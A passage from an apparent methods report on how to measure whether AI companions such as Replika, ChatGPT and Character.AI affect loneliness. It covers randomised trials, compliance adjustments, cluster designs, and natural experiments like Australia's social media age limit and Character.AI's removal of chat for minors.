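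Ferguson is concerned that participants can guess what the researchers hope to find. People who have read that social media is bad for them, and give it up for a study, may report feeling better whether or not they do. Withdrawal would make short breaks look less beneficial than they are, while expectations would make breaks of any length look more beneficial. Both could affect the same trial.

Weekly measurements help to separate the two, because withdrawal should fade. In the ChatGPT trial, the gap between the groups in time spent socialising grew from day to day, which is hard to explain by early enthusiasm. Expectations would probably also have improved reported mood, which did not change. The one-day group helps a little to control for expectations, since its members had also agreed to stop. But people who give up AI for two weeks may still expect more from stopping than people who give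 it up for a day.

### How partial compliance shrinks the effect

Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to use a companion for three months and another 1,000 to avoid companions. Using one makes people 0.20 SD lonelier. Only 60% of the first group use the companion, and 10% of the second group download one anyway. The first group's average rises by 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 SD and the second group's by 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 SD, so the measured difference is

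0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 SD.

Imperfect compliance has halved the effect, from 0.20 to 0.10 SD. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 1,570 people per group instead of 390, so this trial of 1,000 per group would miss it about four times out of ten.

Comparing the 600 people who used the companion with the control group can give the wrong answer, because only the full groups of 1,000 were formed at random. Suppose the 400 who didn't use it have busy social lives and are normally 0.30 SD less lonely than the other 600. Even without a companion, the 600 would then have been 0.12 SD lonelier than the average of their group, and the comparison would give an effect of 0.30 SD, 50% larger than the true one.

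Researchers should instead compare everyone as assigned, then divide by the difference in use between the groups:

0.10 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.20 SD.

Using random assignment as an instrument for companion use gives an estimate of the effect on people who used a companion because of their assignment. It assumes that the assignment affected loneliness only through companion use, and that nobody did the opposite of what they were told. The first assumption would fail if, for example, only one group received weekly calls from a researcher checking on their use, and people enjoyed the calls.

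In the ChatGPT trial, 81% of the two-week group who completed the final survey had complied fully. Dividing the estimated effect of 0.10 SD by 0.81 to adjust for non-compliance gives about 0.12 SD. This adjustment is probably slightly too large for the breaches the team detected, because a single message counted as a violation and most of those who broke the rule may have stayed away on other days. However, the team could detect messages only in ChatGPT and relied on participants to admit using another assistant on their phones. If some participants did so without admitting it, the effect of actually stopping would be larger.

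Guingrich and Graziano achieved much better compliance. They paid participants at least $110, added weekly bonuses and checked time-stamped screenshots. The Replika group used the app on 6.6 days out of seven. But these participants had a reason to open Replika that ordinary users don't have.

### A few minutes a day for a few weeks

People in these trials mostly used chatbots briefly.

| Participants | What they had to do | Length |
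|---|---|---|
| 155 US adults | Chat with Replika or play word games for 10 minutes a day | 21 days |
| 296 students in Canada | Text a chatbot or a student, or write a sentence, every day | 14 days |
| 981 adults | Use ChatGPT for at least 5 minutes a day | 28 days |
| 1,364 US adults | Hold 12 conversations with a chatbot, or none | 3 weeks |
| 2,028 UK adults | Talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes each weekday | 4 weeks |
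| 625 US users of ChatGPT | Stop using AI for 14 days or 1 day | 14 days |

The average participant in Fang and colleagues' trial spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. If companions cause harm by taking up evenings that people would have spent with friends, a trial with so little use is unlikely to detect it. The trial also lasted only a month, which is too short for friendships to lapse.

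About 72% of the recruits in that trial had never used a companion chatbot. Someone who chats with Replika because a researcher is paying them may respond quite differently from someone who chose it after a bereavement. These trials therefore estimate the effect of assigned use on newcomers, which may differ from the user effect. In the ChatGPT trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held an account for longer, whereas the amount of daily use made no difference. The trial did not randomise account age, but the pattern is a reason not to rely on newcomers alone.

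The researchers asked participants about their own social lives but did not survey their friends and relatives, so the results omit any spillover onto them. In the ChatGPT trial, the people not surveyed included relatives whom participants asked for recipes and colleagues they brainstormed with.

### Encouraging people to start or stop

An encouragement trial randomises who is encouraged to use a companion, then lets participants decide whether to use it. Researchers might offer half of a large sample a free year's subscription to a companion and the other half a streaming subscription of the same value, so that receiving a gift doesn't explain a difference between the groups. People who accept the companion can use it as much as they like, which is more natural than ten compulsory minutes a day. The trial can also run for a year without anyone checking screenshots.

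A trial that randomises the offer of a free subscription, rather than use itself, needs a much larger sample. If the offer raises use from 30% to 50% and the effect on users is 0.20 SD, the groups will differ by only 0.04 SD, and the trial will need 9,800 people in each. The result applies to people who would start using a companion because the subscription is free. It may be a poor guide to the effect on those who would pay for a companion anyway or refuse a free one.

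Removal trials are better suited to committed users. None of the trials above took companions away from people who relied on them for company, so the obvious next step is to repeat the ChatGPT trial with regular users of Replika or Character.AI. Researchers could assign them to stop for one day, two weeks or eight weeks, and ask them every week about loneliness and time with friends. The weekly questions should continue for at least two months afterwards, to see whether any benefit lasts once people can use the companion again.

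The payment affects who takes part. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A woman who calls her companion her husband would presumably refuse, although the effect on her might be the largest. Researchers could randomly offer people different sums, say $40, $100 or $200 a week, and check whether stopping has a greater effect on those who would stop only for the higher sums. Even a generous offer would leave out the most attached users, so researchers should report how many people refused.

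Removing a companion in a trial doesn't simply reverse the effect of starting to use one. Someone who lost touch with three friends during two years of heavy use is unlikely to win them back in a fortnight. A null result would show that a short break didn't help, but the companion could still have caused the harm.

### Randomising schools and friendship groups

Researchers who want to include spillovers have to randomise groups of people who affect each other. They might ask a random half of a set of schools to run a programme in which pupils, parents and teachers agree to a term without AI companions. Comparing the two groups of schools would include any effect on pupils who had never used a companion.

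Such a trial needs many schools because of the design effect, which is

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of pupils surveyed per school and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in loneliness that lies between schools. With 200 pupils per school and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is about 5.

If the programme cut the share of pupils using companions from 30% to 15%, and the user effect were again 0.20 SD, average loneliness would fall by 0.03 SD without spillovers. Detecting that would take about 87,000 pupils, or roughly 435 schools, in each arm, which is hardly realistic. If spillovers tripled the effect to 0.09 SD, about 48 schools per arm would be enough. A trial of that size could therefore detect harm that spreads through whole friendship networks, but not a slight harm confined to users. Adjusting for loneliness measured before the programme would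 reduce the sample sizes needed, often considerably.

Researchers can learn more by varying the share of people they treat, as vaccine researchers do. They first randomise schools to different shares, then randomise pupils within each school. The figures below are invented average loneliness scores from schools where nearly all pupils use companions. In each school, researchers invited none, 20% or 80% of the pupils to stop for a term.

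| Share invited to stop | Invited pupils | Other pupils | Whole school |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| 20% | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| 80% | 41.5 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

At the schools that invited 80% of pupils, invited pupils score 1.1 points lower on loneliness than their uninvited schoolmates. Researchers running an ordinary trial would report that difference as the effect of stopping. But these schools as a whole score 2.3 points below the schools that invited nobody, because uninvited pupils also became 1.4 points less lonely. Uninvited pupils benefited much less at the schools that invited 20%, presumably because few of their friends had stopped.

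Friendship groups would be cheaper to study than schools. Researchers could recruit groups of five friends and ask all five, one or none to stop using companions for two months. If people benefit more when their whole group stops than when they stop alone, part of the benefit depends on having friends who are also free in the evening. But friendship groups overlap. Someone in a group that carries on may have another friend in a group that stops, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. Recruiting groups from different schools or towns would reduce this problem.

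Researchers can't hide the assignment in group trials either, and students whose whole school has given up companions may expect large benefits. Researchers could give the comparison schools another programme that sounds equally promising, such as an after-school club that doesn't mention AI. But a good club might also reduce loneliness, and the trial would then show only which programme worked better.

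### Assigning children and withdrawing support

Participants in the trials described here were adults or university students, so the results may not apply to 14-year-olds. Paying children who have never used a companion to start using one would be hard to justify, given the deaths alleged in the lawsuits against Character.AI. Asking children who already use companions to pause is easier to defend, as long as both the child and a parent agree. But a parent may learn from the consent form about conversations the child has kept private. Inviting every pupil in a year group, whether or not they use companions, would avoid singling anyone out.

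Taking a companion away can also do harm. About one teenager in eight uses one for emotional or mental health support, and some of them may have nobody else to confide in. Researchers should ask participants about suicidal thoughts before the trial and should not withdraw a companion from anyone who depends on it in a crisis. Other participants could cut down gradually, keep their chat history and have someone to ring. An independent committee should have access to the results as they come in and the power to stop the trial.

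Participants also need to be able to go back to the companion without losing much money. Zhao and colleagues paid the two-week group an $80 bonus only if they complied. That is reasonable for people who use ChatGPT mainly for work, but it could push a distressed teenager to keep abstaining when they should go back. Paying for completed surveys instead would be safer, but compliance would fall, so researchers would have to recruit more people.

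Participants who are given a companion for a trial have to part from it when the trial ends. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and sadness at parting rose in the last week. For about every 23 people assigned a friendlier version rather than a colder one, one additional person became sadder over the month about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. Researchers should tell participants the end date at the start, let them say goodbye, and contact them a few weeks later to ask how they are.

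## Launches, bans and withdrawals as natural experiments

Researchers can hardly pay children to start using a companion, and the most attached adults would refuse to give theirs up for a trial. But companies and governments also change people's access. In November 2025 Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and in December Australia began requiring social media companies to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Such changes need no volunteers, and they reach whole friendship groups at once, so their effects include those that spread between friends. The main difficulty is estimating what would have happened without them.

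### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences uses the change in an unaffected group as a stand-in for the change that the affected group would have had anyway. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed teenagers just before the Australian law took effect and about three months later. These are the shares who used social media every day:

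| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 14–15 (affected) | 78% | 69% |
| Aged 16 and over (unaffected) | 80% | 89% |

Daily use fell by 9 percentage points in the affected group and rose by 9 in the other, so the estimated effect is −9 − 9 = −18 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13. A before-and-after comparison of the affected group alone would have given −9 points.

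The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. That is doubtful because half of the 18 points comes from a rise among older teenagers, who may use social media more each year as they gain independence. Some had presumably turned 16 since the law took effect and were opening accounts for the first time.

Researchers can test this assumption indirectly by looking at earlier years. If daily use had also risen by 9 points among 16-year-olds the previous summer, while staying level among 14-year-olds, the law would explain only half of the 18 points. Researchers can also run the same analysis on groups or outcomes that the event could not have affected. A comparison of 16-year-olds with 18-year-olds should show no effect of an age limit at 16. If an effect appears, something other than the limit is separating the age groups.

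Passing these tests is reassuring but not conclusive, because small surveys can miss a real difference in trends. Whether trends are parallel also depends on whether we measure change in percentage points or in proportion to the starting rate. Suppose depression rises from 10% to 15% in one group and from 20% to 30% in another. Both rates have grown by half, but the second group's rise is 5 points larger. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, therefore puts more trust in comparisons between groups that started at similar levels.

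### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

The best-known study of this kind is behind the 0.09 SD estimate that came up in the argument over small effects. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages, checking students' college email addresses, until it opened to everyone in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when it reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page. They combined the dates with more than 430,000 answers to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. Their basic model was

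poor mental health = level for the group of colleges + level for the survey wave + β × Facebook available + error

The first term removes lasting differences between colleges, and the second removes changes that affected all students alike. β then measures the effect of Facebook's arrival, which was 0.085 SD. The team equates this to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

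About 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005. If Facebook affected only its users, the effect on each user would be 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10 SD. But the survey data do not show who used Facebook, so the estimate includes any harm to students without an account, which is an advantage when measuring a population effect.

Eckles mainly objects that Facebook did not choose colleges at random. It began with elite universities, whose students already reported worse mental health than students at the colleges that joined last. That gap was about as large as the estimated effect. Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, so the plausible range runs from about −0.02 to 0.14. Dropping the last group also makes the result non-significant. The result therefore depends heavily on comparing places like Harvard with community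 colleges.

Braghieri and his co-authors replied that dropping the first group could understate the effect, because those students had more time on Facebook and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles answered that if they were more vulnerable, there is more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same trend. Both points are reasonable. Braghieri's team had checked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived, and had separately compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time. Some harm seems likely, but the 0.085 estimate is less certain than you might expect from 430,000 responses.

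A staggered launch can also bias the estimate, because the basic model sometimes compares colleges that are just getting Facebook with colleges that already have it. If the harm grows with time, mental health in the comparison group is also declining, and the model understates the effect. Braghieri and his co-authors checked their results with newer methods that avoid this problem, and a study of companions should do the same.

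AI companions have had no comparable launch. Replika and ChatGPT opened to people in many places at once, and no campus went from almost no users to 85% within months. If a companion had the same 0.10 SD effect on its users but only 10% of students adopted it, the average across all students would change by 0.01 SD.

### Phone bans and age limits

US school phone bans vary by state and date, which should help researchers estimate their effects. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) used a national survey of parents to compare states with and without bans. It gave more weight to the states without bans whose earlier trends best matched those of the states with bans, a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. The May 2026 version had over 167,000 interviews about children aged 11 to 17, but only three states with bans in force. Florida had two years of data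 after its ban, and Indiana and Louisiana had one year each.

Saffer found no clear effect on screen time or on eight measures of well-being, two of which failed the check for parallel trends. He describes the study as underpowered because it could reliably detect only changes of about 3 percentage points or more. The results are slightly more informative than this suggests. For the six measures that passed the check, his estimates and standard errors make an improvement of much more than 3 points unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible.

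The same survey shows how useful a comparison group can be. The share of parents who said their child shows interest and curiosity fell from 98.5% in 2016 to 79.2% in 2024. A drop that large seems more likely to come from a change in the questionnaire than from a change in children. Comparing states removes the effect of such a change if it affected all states equally.

A later version of Saffer's paper adds data from 2025, when 21 states enforced a ban, and covers ages 14 to 17. It still finds no evidence of better mental health, although most states have only one survey since their ban. Saffer also describes a Norwegian study by Sara Abrahamsson in which girls' mental health improved after schools banned phones. Her study covered ten years and many schools that changed their rules at different times.

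The difficulty in Australia so far is that the age limit has stopped few children from using social media. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the online safety regulator eSafety's own evaluation, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. In the first three months, the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share using such a platform fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of those who kept an account said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in well-being.

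That result provides almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful. If well-being scores correlate at 0.7 between the two surveys, a sample of 803 could reliably detect an average change of about 0.08 SD. Only about 10% of the children lost their accounts, so to produce a change that large, they would have had to improve by an average of more than 0.7 SD, unless the law also helped the others. The law may have had some wider influence, because the share of children who said that most kids their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%.

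The evaluation also compares under-16s only with their own earlier answers, leaving out the roughly 200 teenagers aged 16 or over in eSafety's follow-up. The first survey took place in November and December, near the end of the Australian school year, and the second in March and April. Any seasonal change in mood would look like an effect of the law.

For their main analysis, Barnes and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below an age limit with people just above it, assuming they are otherwise very similar. The estimated difference in daily use at 16 was −5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to 83. The difference cannot exceed 100 points in either direction, so the result rules out almost nothing. Of the 436 teenagers recruited, only 87 were close enough to their 16th birthday to be included in this analysis.

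The law could also have pushed children towards AI companions, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest a large switch. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that eSafety found no statistically significant change in chatbot use. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, 23% to 40% of each age group said they spent less time with AI companions than before the law, and 8% to 12% said they spent more.

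More informative results should follow. eSafety planned further surveys for mid-2026, late 2026 and late 2027, and Barnes and colleagues planned one for December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will measure young adolescents' mental health in four waves.

### Replika users on Reddit

The closest attempt to apply this method to companions uses posts on Reddit. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the largest Replika forum. They treated each person's first post in any Replika forum as the event and compared the year before it with the year after. After matching on earlier activity and language, they had 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of 5,657 to 6,770 people each. One group posted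 about chatbots such as ChatGPT, one about voice assistants such as Alexa, and one about neither.

Software classified the language of each post. The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. Signs of depression increased too. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the team considers positive. In interviews with 18 companion users, people described both feeling understood and withdrawing from others.

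The study covers a much longer period than any trial of companions, and the ChatGPT group helps separate the effect of Replika from that of a general interest in AI. But the users chose when to start, perhaps often because something had gone wrong. Suppose a man's marriage ends two months before his first Replika post. For a year after the separation, 6% of his posts express loneliness, compared with 2% at other times. The share averages 2.7% in the year before his first Replika post and 5.3% in the year after, a rise of 2.7 points that Replika did not cause. If one user in five had a history like this and the others did not change, the average across users would rise by about 0.5 points, which is what the study found for loneliness. Matching people on their average language over the previous year would not prevent this, because a yearly average does not show whether a crisis began in the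 last two months.

A user's first post may also come long after their first use. Someone might use Replika happily for a year and join a forum only when the app changes. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, which upset many users, and some of them probably wrote their first post about that. For them, the study would measure the effect of losing a companion.

Posts are also a poor measure of loneliness. People who feel better may stop writing, and people who have practised talking about their feelings with a chatbot may become more open about them elsewhere. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in tests, but if 1% of posts express loneliness and the software misjudges one post in ten, only about one in twelve of the posts it flags will be lonely. A change in what people write about could then shift the results. Posts in Replika forums would be especially misleading, because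 users by definition have none before the event and the posts are full of words about company and relationships.

The findings justify a closer look at distress among people who take up Replika, but they don't establish that the app made them lonelier. A stronger study would survey people regularly, including some who hadn't started using the app yet, and ask them when they first used it.

### Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat

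Character.AI's decision to remove open-ended chat for under-18s avoids part of this problem because the teenagers did not choose it. The company announced in October 2025 that they would lose the chat by 25 November, while adults would keep it. In the meantime, it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day. They could still use other features, such as making stories and videos.

Suppose that 10% of teenagers used Character.AI, that half of those moved to another chatbot, and that companion use makes people 0.20 SD lonelier. Diluted across all teenagers, the removal would reduce average loneliness by

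0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01 SD.

A difference-in-differences estimate needs four averages, each with its own sampling error. With n people in each of the four cells, its standard error is √(4/n) SD, and the number needed for 80% power is

n = 4 × 2.8² / 0.01² = 313,600.

The study would need about 1.25 million interviews, and few surveys of teenagers are nearly that large. It becomes feasible if researchers include only people already known to use Character.AI. Among them the average effect is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 SD.

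| Who takes part | Expected effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| All teenagers, fresh samples | 0.01 SD | 313,600 in each of four cells |
| Known users, fresh samples | 0.10 SD | 3,140 in each of four cells |
| Known users, same people before and after | 0.10 SD | 940 in each of two groups |

The last row assumes that each person's two loneliness scores correlate at 0.7. Researchers must therefore study events like this among known users, then multiply the result by users' share of the population to estimate the effect on everyone. That estimate leaves out spillovers onto non-users, and measuring those would require a separate sample of users' friends.

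Researchers have to identify the users before the event. Asking teenagers in 2026 whether they used Character.AI in 2025 would miss those who have forgotten or would rather not say, and it would not show how lonely they were then. Only a panel that happened to ask about the app in 2025 could avoid both problems. The company's sale could create a second event, since under-18s would lose their accounts, but they have already lost the feature that mattered most.

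### Comparing users just under and over 18

The natural comparison group is slightly older users, who kept the chat. However, many people leave school or move away at 18, which can itself make them lonelier. Researchers can allow for this by including people in both age groups who never used Character.AI. The invented figures below are changes in loneliness over the six months after the removal.

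| | Aged 17 | Aged 18–19 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Character.AI before | −1.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Never used it | 0.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Comparing users alone suggests that losing the chat reduced loneliness by 2 points. But there is also a 1.5-point gap among non-users, who had no chat to lose, so the estimated effect of the removal is only 0.5 points. This estimate is valid if leaving home is equally hard for users and non-users. If it is harder for users, the removal will look more helpful than it was.

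A regression discontinuity design, which relies on people very close to 18, has the less obvious flaw that the affected teenagers get the chat back on their 18th birthday.

| Age when the chat ended | Months without it over the next six months |
|---|---|
| 17 years 3 months | 6 |
| 17 years 9 months | 3 |
| 17 years 11 months | 1 |
| 18 years 1 month | 0 |

People closest in age on either side of the cut-off differ by only a few weeks of access, which is unlikely to affect their friendships. Grouping people by their age at follow-up doesn't help, because someone who has just turned 18 has gone without the chat for almost as long as someone about to turn 18. Barnes and colleagues could use the age cut-off because they were measuring current social media use, which can change as soon as someone turns 16. For loneliness, researchers would do better to compare people aged about 17 with people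 aged 18 or 19, though they would then have to adjust for age.

False ages would also weaken the measured effect. If a quarter of the 17-year-old users had registered as adults and kept the chat, the effect would shrink from 0.10 to 0.075 SD, and each group would need about 1,670 people instead of 940. Results from 17-year-olds may also not apply to 13-year-olds, the group parents worry about most.

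### Retired models, outages and state laws

Companies also withdraw individual models. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The dates are precise, but the change applied everywhere, so there is no unaffected region. Researchers could compare people who used GPT-4o as a companion with people who used it for coding, or with users of Claude, but these groups differ in many other ways. People who lost GPT-4o could also start talking to its successor the same day, so such a study could measure distress at losing a familiar personality but not the effects of having no companion.

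Outages are attractive as natural experiments because their timing is close to random. If 2,000 companion users were already keeping an evening diary, researchers could see whether they rang a friend on the night the service failed. But most outages last only hours, and users expect the companion to come back. Other services may also fail at the same time. In November 2025 a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and the social network X, so a quieter evening might have had nothing to do with chatbots.

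State laws last longer. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 with similar requirements and extra protections for minors, including reminders at least every three hours to take a break.

These laws are weak natural experiments for loneliness. They leave people's access in place, and a reminder probably has a much smaller effect than a ban. A company may also find it easier to change its product for the whole country than for one state. Users in Texas would then see the same reminders, and the comparison would show no effect even if the reminders worked. The two laws also took effect within two months of each other, with Character.AI's removal in between. As with phone bans, even with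 thousands of interviews, the comparison includes only two states, either of which could have had an unusual year for other reasons.

The laws may be more useful for studying rare crises. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will not cover the period before the law, and a rise could reflect better detection rather than more crises, so researchers would need to compare them with hospital records.

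Legislators could make future laws easier to evaluate. A state that planned to restrict AI companions for minors could pay for a survey of users a year beforehand, then start enforcement in some counties six months before others, choosing the order by lottery. The staggered start only works if companies can tell which county a user is in. A state could more easily randomise which schools receive a new programme first.

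### Losing a companion and never having had one

A ban affects current users and future ones differently. A 16-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for two years may grieve when it disappears, but a 12-year-old who would have started next year hasn't formed that attachment.

Suppose losing a companion makes someone 0.30 SD lonelier at first, and this increase halves every month. They also start to see more of their friends, which lowers their loneliness by an amount that grows steadily from zero to 0.20 SD over six months.

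| Time since the loss | Distress at losing it | Benefit of living without it | Overall change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.12 SD |
| 3 months | +0.04 | −0.10 | −0.06 SD |
| 6 months | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 SD |

Researchers who studied a withdrawal for only a month would conclude that companions had protected people from loneliness, but after six months they would conclude that companions had caused it. They should therefore survey participants several times after the withdrawal, and ask separately whether participants miss the companion and how much time they spend with friends.

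To estimate the effect of never having had a companion, researchers need to follow children who reach the usual starting age after a restriction begins. They could compare 14-year-olds in 2028 who never had access with 14-year-olds of the same year in a similar place without the restriction. The first group would not be grieving the loss of a companion. But researchers could not know for certain which of them would have become users, so they would have to compare all the children in both places, which would again dilute the effect. Detecting the 0.06 SD effect worked out earlier would require about 4,360 children in each place, and enough places to average out local differences.
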